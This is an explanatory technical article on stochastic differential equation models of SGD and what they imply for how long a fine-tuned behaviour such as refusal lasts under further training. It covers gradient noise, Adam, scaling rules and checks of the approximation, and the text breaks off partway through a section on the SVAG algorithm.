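# What stochastic differential equation models of SGD predict about how long fine-tuned behaviour lasts

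## Fine-tuned behaviour, gradient noise and the question of persistence

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic procedure for training neural networks. It adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, in many small steps, each computed from a small random batch of the training data. Because the batches are random, two runs on the same data end with different weights. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) models this process in continuous time, with one term for the average direction of motion and one for the randomness. Since about 2015 researchers have used SDEs to study how networks train. The same equations bear on the more practical question of how long a behaviour trained into a language model will last once the weights start changing again.

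### How weights hold a behaviour

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text, from which it learns grammar, facts and general skills. They then train the same weights further on smaller, more carefully chosen data, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. Fine-tuning is further training of this kind, whoever does it, and a fine-tuned behaviour is a tendency in the model's outputs that this training produces. Refusal is the usual example. A model that has only been pretrained will continue almost any text, and fine-tuning makes it decline requests for, say, help with a robbery.

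A model computes refusals the same way it computes every other answer, so copying weights can transfer them to another model. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, did this with two pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same design, but only one had been safety-trained. They picked harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered, then copied some of the safety-trained model's weights into the partner. In one pair, copying the MLP weights (the parts that process each token on its own) produced refusals on 27 of 30 prompts from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. Copying the attention weights, which carry information between tokens, produced 10. In five of six searches, adding further blocks of safety-trained weights could lower the number of refusals. Refusal seems to depend on how particular weights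 combine, so training aimed at something else can disturb it in many ways.

Further training can easily disturb fine-tuned behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, declines to explain how to rob a bank. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained it for 200 steps on 1,600 ordinary instructions and answers, and the new version began a numbered plan. The same amount of training on school arithmetic problems left the refusal in place. Of 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, all trained on harmless data, 84 complied with harmful requests at a rate at least 10 percentage points higher than the original model's. Chance also played a part, since the compliance rates of versions of one model trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by a median of 5 points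 and by as much as 26. A seed fixes the order of the batches, but in this kind of training it usually also fixes the starting values of some added weights, so gradient noise may not explain the whole spread.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) treats forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. "Lost" can be defined the same way for behaviours, so that a model has lost its refusal when it stops refusing, regardless of its internal activity. The distinction matters because Cao and colleagues also fitted simple classifiers to the internal activity of each original model, and these still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions.

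### The update and its noise

Write θ for the list of all the weights and L(θ) for the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training data. The gradient g(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Computing it exactly would mean going through every training example at every step. SGD instead draws a minibatch of B random examples, averages their gradients to get an estimate ĝ, and moves the weights a little way against it:

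θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ĝ(θₖ)

Here k is the step number and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The difference between ĝ and g is the gradient noise, a sampling error that arises because ĝ is computed from a batch instead of the full dataset. The noise averages to zero. Its covariance matrix Σ describes its typical size along each direction in weight space and how errors in different directions are correlated. If C is the covariance for a single example and B is the batch size, then Σ is approximately C/B as long as the batch is much smaller than the dataset. Quadrupling the batch size therefore halves the typical error.

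Each step has a part due to the average gradient and a part due to noise, and the two accumulate at different rates over a run. Suppose that along some direction the average gradient stays at 0.01, the noise has a typical size of 0.25, and the learning rate η is 0.01. In a single step, the noise moves the weights by about 0.0025 and the average gradient moves them by only 0.0001. But the noise varies randomly from step to step and largely cancels, so its total grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 625 steps the two contributions are about equal. After 10,000 steps, the average gradient has moved the weights by 1 and the noise has moved them by about 0.25. The steady part of the motion is called drift, and the part that accumulates from noise is called diffusion.

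### A valley with two weights

That calculation left out the shape of the loss. A model with two weights, x and y, might have the loss L = ½(10x² + 0.001y²). Its graph is a long valley with steep walls in the x direction and a nearly level floor in the y direction. Curvature is how fast the gradient changes along a direction, which here is 10 along x and 0.001 along y. The Hessian is the matrix of these curvatures and the cross-terms between weights. Its largest eigenvalue, here 10, is called the sharpness.

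With η = 0.01 and no noise, each step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.99999. After 100 steps x is practically zero, while y has lost a thousandth of its value. (A learning rate above 2/10 would make x overshoot the bottom by more each time, and the run would diverge.) Suppose instead that the run starts at the bottom, with noise of size 0.25 added to both gradients. After 10,000 steps x is typically about 0.006 from the centre, because the steep gradient in x keeps pulling it back. The gradient in y is much weaker, so y has typically wandered about 0.24.

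Whether that wandering affects a behaviour can be estimated from the behaviour's Fisher matrix F, but not from the Hessian of the new loss. To compute F for refusal, one samples the model's answers to harmful requests and finds the gradient of each answer's log-probability with respect to the weights. Each entry of F is the product of two of that gradient's entries, averaged over the answers. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses F to estimate the effect of a small movement Δθ in the weights. If the model starts out behaving exactly as intended, the movement changes its answers by about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, measured in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Suppose F's diagonal entry for y is 4. Then the drift-free wandering of 0.24 changes the model's answers to harmful requests by about 0.12.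 If the entry is close to zero, the same wandering barely changes them.

A direction in parameter space can be flat for arithmetic problems and steep for refusal, and the chance that a behaviour survives depends heavily on how common such directions are. Springer and colleagues model alignment as depending on a few very sensitive directions among a great many that hardly matter. A random movement in billions of dimensions would almost always miss the sensitive ones, but Springer and colleagues argue that real training does not move at random, and that the curvature of the new task's loss can bend its path into those directions.

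### The ball in the shaken bowl

Brownian motion is the jitter of a pollen grain in water: countless small independent kicks, which carry the grain a typical distance proportional to the square root of the time. An SDE combines this jitter with a steady motion. Picture a ball in a bowl of thick syrup on a shaking table. In a short time dt the slope moves the ball downhill by an amount proportional to dt, and the shaking moves it by a random amount proportional to the square root of dt. In symbols,

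dX = b(X) dt + σ(X) dW,

where X is the ball's position, b is the drift, σ is the strength of the shaking and dW is a small piece of Brownian motion. For SGD, the position stands for the weights and the height of the bowl for the loss. The syrup is there because plain SGD has no momentum; Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, uses the image of an overdamped marble sliding downhill.

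SGD first moves the weights toward a minimum of the loss, and then the weights fluctuate around it. Li, Tai and E (2015), in *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms*, calculated when fluctuation overtakes descent in a one-weight example with the loss x². If the weight starts at x = 1 and the learning rate is 0.005, descent dominates for about the first 264 steps and fluctuation dominates after that.

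The picture of a ball in a shaken bowl is a good one, but it misleads in several places. One is that each minibatch has its own loss, so the bowl itself changes shape from step to step rather than being shaken from outside. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya et al., 2026) considers a single weight whose curvature has mean λ and varies from batch to batch with variance Γ. Under the standard SDE with learning rate η, the spread of the weight stays finite if ηΓ is below 2λ. For SGD, the limit is lower, at λ(2 − ηλ). With λ = 1, η = 0.5 and Γ = 3.5, the SDE therefore predicts a finite spread, while the spread under SGD grows without bound. At η = 0.01 the two limits differ by only half a percent, so the discrepancy matters mainly at large learning rates.

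Gradient noise is also uneven across directions. Ignashin and colleagues build on the empirical observation that it is roughly proportional to curvature, which makes it weak along flat directions. If this holds in the two-weight valley and the noise across the valley is unchanged, 10,000 steps move y only about 0.0024, a hundredth of the earlier figure and less than the spread in x. The spread along nearly flat directions still keeps growing, but slowly. The algebra in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo, 2025) implies that N training examples produce noise in at most N − 1 directions at any given point. With 1,600 examples, nearly all the directions in an 8-billion-weight model therefore have no noise at that point.

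For persistence, the biggest problem with picturing training as a ball in a single bowl is that new data change the loss. The developer trained the refusal near the minimum of one loss. The new loss has its minimum somewhere else, so the model's parameters start on a slope.

Two methods used in practice, Adam and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), complicate these predictions. Most language models are trained with Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so that weights with small and large gradients move by more similar amounts. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. This uses fewer computing resources and restricts the motion to far fewer directions.

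### Three situations, three ways to lose a behaviour

Persistence is easiest to forecast when the developer does the further training, for example by training a model on code after teaching it to refuse. The developer knows the data and the optimiser, and can pause training to test the model.

A developer may also change the learning-rate schedule, which sets how η varies over a run. This alters both drift and diffusion. Li and colleagues showed that a higher rate speeds up the initial descent and enlarges the fluctuations that follow. A long run at a low rate may therefore harm a behaviour more or less than a short run at a high one, depending on whether drift or diffusion causes the damage.

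Fine-tuning by a later user is the hardest case to forecast. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can train it for as long as they like on data the developer never sees, so a useful forecast has to cover a range of possible runs.

In any of these situations, the average gradient of the loss on new data may happen to lower the probability of refusing, so that following it removes the behaviour. This requires no randomness, and training on the full dataset at every step would have the same effect. The time it takes is roughly proportional to 1/η, and Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured that scaling in small transformers.

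Gradient noise can also erode a behaviour. In directions where the new loss is flat but the old behaviour is sensitive, random parameter changes accumulate because the loss gradient doesn't reverse them. The squared distance grows as η² times the number of steps, where η is the learning rate, so the time to reach a given distance scales as 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore quadruples the time this erosion takes, whereas it only doubles the time for a consistent gradient to move the parameters the same distance. Luo and colleagues found the 1/η² scaling in the decay of the internal representations behind a behaviour, long after the behaviour itself had disappeared from the outputs.

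Fine-tuned behaviour can also collapse suddenly if the weights leave a basin, a region within which performance hardly changes. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found such basins by randomly perturbing the weights of language models. Pretraining creates a basin for basic capabilities, and later fine-tuning creates more specific ones for safety, mathematics or coding. If noise has to lift the weights over a barrier in the loss, the waiting time is typically exponential in the barrier's height, as Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) note in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. Going from a barrier of 5 to one of 10, in units of the noise level, multiplies the wait by about 150. But the edge of the basin for refusal may not be a barrier in the new training loss, in which case the gradient of that loss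 can carry the weights across without this wait.

A falling refusal rate looks much the same whether the cause is a push from the gradient, wear or noise-driven escape. An ordinary gradient calculation already predicts the push, and the random term of an SDE adds only the spread between runs. The random term could give a developer new information about wear and noise-driven escape.

### From diffusion models of SGD to studies of forgetting

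Researchers were using continuous equations to approximate noisy algorithms before deep learning. In 1993, Heskes and Kappen studied the equilibrium of an SDE related to SGD with batches of a single example. The present line of work began with two independent papers in 2015, one by Li, Tai and E and the other by Mandt and colleagues. In *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018), Li, Tai and E describe these as the first papers they know of to use SDEs to study the precise behaviour of stochastic gradient algorithms. They say that both papers relied on heuristic arguments. Proofs followed in 2017 and, under more general conditions, in 2018.

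*Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2017) points out that learning rate and batch size appear in the SDE only as the ratio η/B, so runs with the same ratio should behave alike. As predicted, an image classifier trained with a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128 had nearly the same learning curve as one trained with 0.005 and 640. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) calls this ratio a temperature and takes the noise covariance to be the empirical Fisher matrix, a variant of the Fisher matrix that uses the training labels instead of the model's own. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) derives an SDE for Adam, which implies that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size.

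Most of this work was about how to tune training, or which solutions SGD finds and how well they generalise. Several groups began applying similar mathematics to forgetting in language models only in 2026. They include Luo and colleagues, with their two timescales, and Su and Zhang, whose *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) bounds the chance that a single run erases a given fact. Su and Zhang had to fine-tune with plain SGD because, under Adam, the responses they measured stopped scaling in proportion to the size of a disturbance after about ten steps.

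## Writing the stochastic differential equation for a training run

The equation for plain SGD comes from matching two quantities: the average change in the weights over one step, and the covariance of that change. Write the minibatch gradient as ĝ = ∇L(θ) + ξ, where ∇L is the average gradient and ξ the gradient noise, with covariance Σ(θ). One update then changes the weights by

Δθ = −η∇L(θ) − ηξ.

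Averaged over all the batches SGD might draw, this change is −η∇L(θ), and its covariance is η²Σ(θ).

Now let a general SDE, dX = b(X) dt + σ(X) dW, run for a short time τ from the same point. Brownian motion has variance τ after a time τ, so X moves by about bτ on average, with covariance about σσᵀτ. By convention one SGD step lasts η units of time. With τ = η, the averages match if b = −∇L and the covariances match if σσᵀ = ηΣ, which gives

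dX = −∇L(X) dt + √η Σ(X)^(1/2) dW.

In the example from the first section, 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 last 100 units of time. The drift is therefore 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the diffusion is √0.01 × 0.25 × √100 = 0.25, the same as from counting steps.

A varying learning rate can be written as h·uₜ, where h is its highest value and uₜ lies between 0 and 1. The factor uₜ then multiplies both terms of the equation, so the drift becomes −uₜ∇L and the noise becomes uₜ√h Σ^(1/2) (Perko, 2025, *Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement*).

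### What the approximation guarantees

The Brownian motion in the equation has nothing to do with the batches that a particular run draws, so a solution of the SDE cannot follow that run's weights. Li and colleagues compare averages instead. Take a test function φ, meaning a smooth function of the weights that grows no faster than a polynomial. The SDE is a weak approximation of order α if, for every such φ,

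|E φ(θₖ) − E φ(X at time kη)| ≤ K η^α for all k up to T/η,

where E is an average over the randomness and K does not depend on η. For a behaviour, φ could be the probability that the model refuses a certain request. The bound then concerns the average refusal probability over many runs, and a single run may land far from it.

Li and colleagues proved that the equation above is a weak approximation of order 1. They assume that SGD draws its batches independently and that the loss has a continuous gradient and generalised derivatives up to third order that grow at most polynomially. They also assume that each batch's gradient is Lipschitz, meaning that moving the weights a distance r changes the gradient by at most a constant times r. The constant can vary between batches as long as all its moments are finite. They consider the Lipschitz condition probably the most restrictive. Deep networks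 generally violate it far from the origin because they multiply layers of weights together, but changing the loss there doesn't affect a run that never goes that far.

The proof adds up the errors from T/η steps, each about η², for a total of order η. But an early error also affects every later step, and K must be large enough to account for this amplification. *Semi-groups of stochastic gradient descent and online principal component analysis* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2017) gives a shorter proof in which the bound on the amplification grows exponentially with T. The guarantee therefore holds for a fixed T as η shrinks.

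Because of this restriction, the theorem covers the push from new data but not the slow erosion from noise. The 1/η steps that a steady gradient needs take a fixed amount of time, but the 1/η² steps that noise needs take 1/η units of time, which exceeds any fixed T once η is small enough. A different equation may apply over the longer span. *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (Wang, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) uses a "slow SDE" from earlier work for models whose minima form a connected surface, along which gradient noise moves the weights over about 1/η² steps.

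K also depends on the number of weights, and Li and colleagues do not estimate how strongly. This is a concern for a model with 8 billion weights. *Stochastic Modified Equations for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Infinite-Dimensional Hilbert Spaces* (2026) partly eases it by proving a weak approximation in infinite-dimensional spaces, though for a discrete-time version of the equation. That result also covers only finite time intervals.

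### What the noise term adds

Without the noise term, the equation becomes deterministic gradient flow, dX = −∇L dt. Feng and colleagues point out that gradient flow is also a weak approximation of order 1. *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent* (2017) notes that any smooth, bounded noise matrix gives the same order. Noise displaces a single run by order √η, but the displacements largely cancel when averaged over runs, leaving an effect of order η.

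The flat direction y from the first section is an example. If noise of size s acts on y for a time T and the average gradient is zero, the mean of y² is ηTs². Gradient flow predicts zero, so its error is proportional to η, as the theorem allows, even though it leaves out all of y's motion. With the numbers used before, the error is 0.01 × 100 × 0.25² = 0.0625.

If the behaviour's Fisher entry for y is F, the expected slow damage to the behaviour is about ½FηTs², which is of order η. The first-order theorem allows errors of the same order, so it cannot guarantee an accurate forecast of this damage, which the noise term was included to predict.

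*Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (Perko, 2025) also provides evidence that the noise term helps. It calculates the part of the error proportional to η for gradient flow and for two first-order SDEs. In linear regression, the SDEs were usually more accurate than gradient flow because the data contain noise that no choice of weights can fit. The ranking depended on the batch size and on the kurtosis of the inputs, a measure of how often extreme values occur.

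Individual paths of SGD and the SDE can also be compared, by constructing the Brownian motion to follow the batches as closely as possible. Fontaine, De Bortoli and Durmus (2020), in *Convergence rates and approximation results for SGD and its continuous-time counterpart*, found a typical gap of order √η between SGD and gradient flow at a constant learning rate. For the SDE, the √η part of the gap is multiplied by a number that measures how far the gradient noise is from Gaussian, and larger batches make the noise more Gaussian. A batch size of order 1/√η is enough to bring the SDE's gap down to order η (up to a logarithm), while gradient flow needs one of order 1/η. At η = 0.0001, these batch sizes are on the scale of 100 and 10,000.

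The batch-size result assumes some noise in every direction, which 1,600 training examples cannot produce in a model with billions of weights. Keslin and Wu (2026), in *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD*, bound the largest gap over a whole trajectory and allow heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are common. Their results concern long runs with a shrinking learning rate.

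### The second-order equation

A better weak approximation needs a correction to the drift. Gradient flow bends continuously as the gradient changes, whereas SGD commits to one gradient for the whole step. Over a time η, gradient flow moves the weights by about −η∇L + ½η²H∇L, where H is the Hessian. The average SGD step is just −η∇L. Adding −½ηH∇L to the drift removes the difference, and because H∇L is half the gradient of |∇L|², the corrected equation is

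dX = −∇(L + ¼η|∇L|²) dt + √η Σ^(1/2) dW.

Li and colleagues proved that this equation's error is of order η², under stronger smoothness conditions and provided the noise matrix is the true Σ. When η is small, damage of order η is larger than this error, so this is the equation that justifies a forecast of noise-driven damage, at least over a fixed time.

With η = 0.01, SGD multiplies x by 0.9 at each step along the steep direction of the two-weight valley, where the curvature is 10. Over the same interval, gradient flow multiplies x by e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905, and the corrected drift multiplies it by e^(−0.105) ≈ 0.900.

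The extra term penalises large gradients, which steers the weights towards regions where the loss is level. The term does not contain Σ, and training on the full dataset at every step would also produce it, so this effect does not come from randomness.

### Training in epochs

All the SGD theorems above assume fresh, independent batches. In practice, training usually goes through a shuffled dataset without replacement, then repeats the same examples in the next epoch. Perko's thesis points out that the existing theory does not cover this.

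The difference could be large for slow damage. If a dataset of 1,600 examples is split into batches of 16, an epoch has 100 steps. If the weights barely move during an epoch, the deviations from the dataset's average gradient must sum to zero by its end, because every example has been used once. In a flat direction with noise of 0.25 and η = 0.01, the random displacement peaks at about 0.0125 halfway through each epoch and returns to nearly zero. Independent batches would produce a displacement of 0.25 after 100 epochs. Real gradients change as the weights move, so the cancellation is incomplete, but the standard equation may badly overstate the random displacement in a run that repeats a small dataset.

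Perko proposes replacing Brownian motion with an "epoched" version that reuses the same random path, possibly reshuffled, in every epoch. He proves that solutions of the new equation converge when the loss is strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction) and the learning rate decays suitably. He does not prove that these solutions approximate SGD.

### Batch size and the linear scaling rule

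Since Σ is approximately C/B for batches of size B, the noise term is √(η/B) C^(1/2). The linear scaling rule multiplies both η and B by a factor κ, which leaves the equation unchanged. Each step lasts κ times as long in the equation's time, so the run takes 1/κ as many steps and goes through the same number of examples. If the equation holds, a behaviour has the same chance of surviving in two runs related by this rule.

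Practitioners found the rule by experiment before anyone derived it from an SDE. Malladi and colleagues recount that an earlier analysis recommended raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size instead. This keeps the noise per step constant, since that noise has variance η²C/B. But the accumulated noise is what matters, and it falls because a run with larger batches takes fewer steps over the same data.

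Gradient flow already implies half of the rule. The average path depends only on elapsed time, so a κ-fold larger learning rate needs 1/κ as many steps. The noise term adds that the batch size must also grow by a factor of κ to keep the spread between runs the same.

### Momentum

With momentum, each update uses a running sum of past gradients, m ← βm + ĝ, followed by θ ← θ − γm. The coefficient β is typically 0.9. The ball in the shaken bowl now has inertia, so its state includes a velocity V as well as a position X. Li and colleagues derive

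dV = −(μV + ∇L) dt + √h Σ^(1/2) dW,  dX = V dt,

with h = √γ and a friction coefficient μ = (1 − β)/√γ. One step lasts √γ units of time.

A forecaster can usually skip this equation when the learning rate is small. Wang and colleagues proved that SGD with learning rate γ and momentum β is close, in the weak sense, to plain SGD with learning rate η = γ/(1 − β). The error is of order √(η/(1 − β)) over about 1/η steps. For example, SGD with γ = 0.001 and β = 0.9 behaves much like plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01.

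Momentum smooths individual steps but does little to reduce wandering over a long run. In an example with a constant average gradient, β = 0.9 cuts the variance of a single step by a factor of 19. But each batch's noise carries over into later steps, so successive steps are correlated. As a result, momentum lowers the final variance by at most the equivalent of about 9.5 steps of plain SGD, however long the run.

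Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on five classification tasks. Average accuracy with and without momentum differed by at most 0.7 percentage points. They did not measure whether older behaviours survived. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, momentum clearly helped at large batch sizes, where the best learning rate was too high for the approximation to hold.

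### Adam

Write m and v for Adam's running averages of the gradient and of its square. Ignoring corrections for the first few steps, the update is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)ĝ,  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)ĝ²,  θ ← θ − ηm/(√v + ε),

with every operation applied separately to each weight. The small number ε prevents division by zero.

If one weight's gradient has a constant average ḡ and noise of size s, much larger than ḡ, then √v settles near s. Ignoring the smoothing of m, each step moves the weight by about −ηḡ/s on average, plus noise of size about η. After k steps the drift is kηḡ/s and the spread is √k η. Since s is proportional to 1/√B, the drift and spread stay fixed if η grows as √B while k shrinks as 1/B. Malladi and colleagues therefore count one Adam step as η² units of time.

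Their full equation follows the weights θ, the average gradient m and a rescaled second moment u = Bv:

dθ = −(√γ₂(t)/γ₁(t)) P⁻¹ m dt

dm = c₁(∇L − m) dt + σ₀c₁C^(1/2) dW

du = c₂(diag(C) − u) dt

Here σ₀ = η/√B, c₁ = (1 − β₁)/η² and c₂ = (1 − β₂)/η². The matrix P = σ₀ diag(u)^(1/2) + ε₀√γ₂(t) I, with ε₀ = εη, corresponds to Adam's denominator. The factors γᵢ(t) = 1 − e^(−cᵢt) reproduce Adam's bias corrections and soon approach 1.

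The approximation error is of order η² for up to T/η² steps, after an initial stretch that the theorem leaves out. This result holds in a noise-dominated limit where σ₀ stays fixed as η shrinks, so the gradient noise must grow in proportion to 1/η. The limit is an idealisation because a real batch has at least one example, which limits the noise. Malladi and colleagues also show in a simplified setting that no SDE approximation exists when the noise is much smaller than the average gradient. A fine-tuning run on very unfamiliar data could start with an average gradient that large relative to the noise.

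With the learning rate and number of steps held fixed, a larger batch reduces only the spread of a behaviour under SGD, but increases only its drift under Adam when gradient noise dominates. Adam also removes some of the protection that weak gradient noise gives flat directions under SGD, because a weight with little noise takes steps about as large as any other unless ε dominates the denominator of Adam's update.

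For a batch κ times as large, keeping all the constants in the equation fixed requires

η → √κ η,  β₁ → 1 − κ(1 − β₁),  β₂ → 1 − κ(1 − β₂),  ε → ε/√κ,

with 1/κ as many steps. In Malladi and colleagues' larger experiments, small-batch and large-batch models trained this way differed by at most 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on images and 0.5 in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on text.

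### Noise in the drift

The sharpest contrast with SGD comes from SignSGD, a stripped-down relative of Adam that moves each weight by exactly η against the sign of its minibatch gradient. Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, derived its SDE. If the noise is Gaussian and independent between weights, and r is a weight's average gradient divided by its noise, then

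dX = −erf(r/√2) dt + √η √(1 − erf(r/√2)²) dW,

where erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1. One step again lasts η. For an average gradient of 0.01 and noise of 0.25, r is 0.04 and the minibatch gradient has the correct sign 51.6% of the time. The weight therefore advances by only 3.2% of η per step on average.

They divide training into three phases by the value of r. When r is above about 2.1, the sign is nearly always right and the weight moves at full speed. When r is below about 1.4, the speed is roughly 0.8r, so doubling the noise halves the drift. Values in between form an intermediate phase. Noise doesn't affect the drift under SGD, so an estimate of the push on a behaviour can ignore Σ for SGD but not for sign-based or adaptive methods.

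SignSGD also tolerates extreme noise. With one heavy-tailed distribution of infinite variance, the coefficient 0.8 falls only to about 0.7, whereas SGD diverges.

The same paper gives an SDE for AdamW, the version of Adam that shrinks the weights slightly at each step (weight decay). Malladi and colleagues keep only the noise variance in the second moment, but this SDE also includes (∇L)², so it does not require the noise to dominate the gradient. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues argue that the earlier equation is accurate mainly near minima, and theirs tracked Adam more closely in their tests on small networks, including a transformer trained on images of handwritten digits. For fine-tuning a large language model, the ratio of gradient to noise at the start of the run seems a better guide to which equation to use.

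### Moving a run from batch 64 to batch 256

Suppose a developer has measured how well refusals survive 10,000 steps at batch 64 and wants to repeat the run at batch 256, so κ = 4. The two rules give:

| | SGD, batch 64 | SGD, batch 256 | Adam, batch 64 | Adam, batch 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Steps | 10,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| β₁ | – | – | 0.9 | 0.6 |
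| β₂ | – | – | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ε | – | – | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Length in SDE time | 100 | 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

Under SGD, the larger batch halves the gradient noise, for example from 0.25 to 0.125. With an average gradient of 0.01, both runs have a drift of 1 and a spread of 0.25. If the developer had left the learning rate at 0.01 and trained on the same data, the drift would have been 0.25 and the spread about 0.06. Refusals might well have survived better, but only because the weights had moved a quarter as far. Failing to raise the learning rate with Adam would halve both the drift and the spread.

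The SGD rule breaks down when the batch is too large. In a direction with curvature 10, one step at a learning rate of 0.04 multiplies the weight by 0.6, while four steps at the original rate of 0.01 multiply it by 0.656. At batch 1,280 the rule gives a learning rate of 0.2, and the weight no longer settles. The Adam rule also has a limit, because a tenfold larger batch reduces β₁ from 0.9 to zero.

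For AdamW, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues also double the learning rate, but they double the weight decay too and set β₁ to 0.8 and β₂ to 0.998. Their rule preserves a bound on the final loss and the relative speeds of the three moving quantities. It may work better in practice, and they tested it on a language model with 160 million parameters. But two runs can reach the same loss and still differ in how long an old behaviour lasts, so comparing persistence requires a rule that preserves the whole distribution of weights. Malladi and colleagues' rule is designed to do this where its assumptions hold.

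It is doubtful that these scaling rules hold over wide ranges of batch size in language-model training. If the square-root rule matched runs at every learning rate, the best learning rate would also grow as √B. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) reports that the best learning rate for a model with 30 million parameters rose only about threefold between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, while the rule predicts a 32-fold rise. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) compared 216 combinations of scaling rules on a language model and found that the best combination changed with the target batch size.

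*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the square-root rule as a local approximation. The best learning rate levels off as batches grow. Also, when the batch size increases mid-run, v still reflects the noisier small batches for roughly 250 steps with β₂ = 0.996. During those steps, Adam divides by too large a number and moves the weights less than it should under the rule.

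## Checking whether the equation describes the run

The approximation theorems guarantee that the error shrinks with the learning rate, but they don't give its size at the learning rate a developer uses. The developer therefore has to test the equation on the run itself or on a copy that takes less compute. Six checks can expose different kinds of failure, though none can prove that the equation is right. If the forecast is about refusals, the checks should compare refusal rates as well as loss or accuracy, because an equation can predict one of these accurately and another poorly.

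### Rescale the batch size and the learning rate

The simplest check is to train several copies of the model with the original hyperparameters and several with hyperparameters rescaled by some factor κ, using the linear scaling rule for SGD or the square-root rule for Adam. If the equation holds, the average refusal rate and the spread between runs should match across the two groups. A gap too large to be chance suggests that the equation doesn't describe the run.

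The copies should differ only in the order of their batches. Any random starting values, such as those of LoRA weights, should stay fixed so that the spread comes from gradient noise. Measuring the spread takes more runs than measuring the average. If refusal rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, ten runs at each setting give the difference between the averages to within about 2 points, but they give each standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value. With fifty runs at each setting, that error falls to a tenth.

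A useful control raises the learning rate fourfold and takes a quarter as many steps, but keeps the original batch size. The SDE predicts that this roughly doubles the spread of the weights across runs and barely changes their average. If the spread does not grow, something other than gradient noise is probably making the runs differ.

Passing this check is weak evidence that the SDE describes the run. *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (Li, Malladi and Arora, 2021) gives an example in which the linear scaling rule always holds and the SDE is still wrong. A loss with a constant slope shows how this can happen. The total movement is then η/B times the sum of the gradients of all the examples drawn, so regrouping the examples into larger batches changes nothing if η/B stays fixed. Suppose that one example in 1,000 has a huge gradient and the rest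 have a gradient of zero. Of the runs that draw 1,000 examples, 37% never draw one with a huge gradient and do not move, while the others make one or more jumps of a fixed size. The SDE instead predicts that the total movement follows a bell curve. In a fine-tuning dataset, a rare harmful conversation could act like the example with the huge gradient.

The point where the scaling rule fails can also be estimated from a single run. Let G be the squared length of the average gradient and N the total variance of the minibatch gradient (the trace of Σ). Li, Malladi and Arora study scale-invariant networks, whose outputs stay the same when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive factor. There the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, so each SGD step moves along a tangent to the sphere of constant weight length and increases the squared length by η²(G + N) on average. In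 the SDE, the average motion follows the sphere and adds no length, so the increase is only η²N. Weight decay balances this growth, so SGD and the SDE settle at different weight lengths unless N is much larger than G.

From this they prove that the rule fails once κ exceeds C²(1 + N/G), meaning that some basic statistic of the two runs differs by more than a factor of C. They found that C² = 2 works well in practice. For example, if a run at batch size 64 has N/G = 7, the limit is κ = 16, so batches larger than 1,024 will not reproduce it. In three image classifiers, the rule broke down close to the predicted batch size.

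G and N take little compute to estimate. The dot product of two independent minibatch gradients averages to G, and the squared length of one minibatch gradient averages to G + N. The proof assumes that the run has reached equilibrium. Fine-tuning runs of a few hundred steps rarely get that far, so the formula is only a rough guide for them.

### Simulate the equation with SVAG

A more direct test would be to solve the SDE numerically and compare the solution with SGD. This would require computing the full-dataset gradient and the noise covariance at very many tiny steps. Shrinking η and the batch size B together takes less computation, but B can't go below 1. Li, Malladi and Arora avoid this limit with an algorithm called Stochastic Variance Amplified Gradient (SVAG).

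SVAG has a setting l, a whole number. At each step it draws two independent batches, with gradients ĝ₁ and ĝ₂, and combines them as

ĝ = ½(1 + √(2l − 1)) ĝ₁ + ½(1 − √(2l − 1)) ĝ₂.

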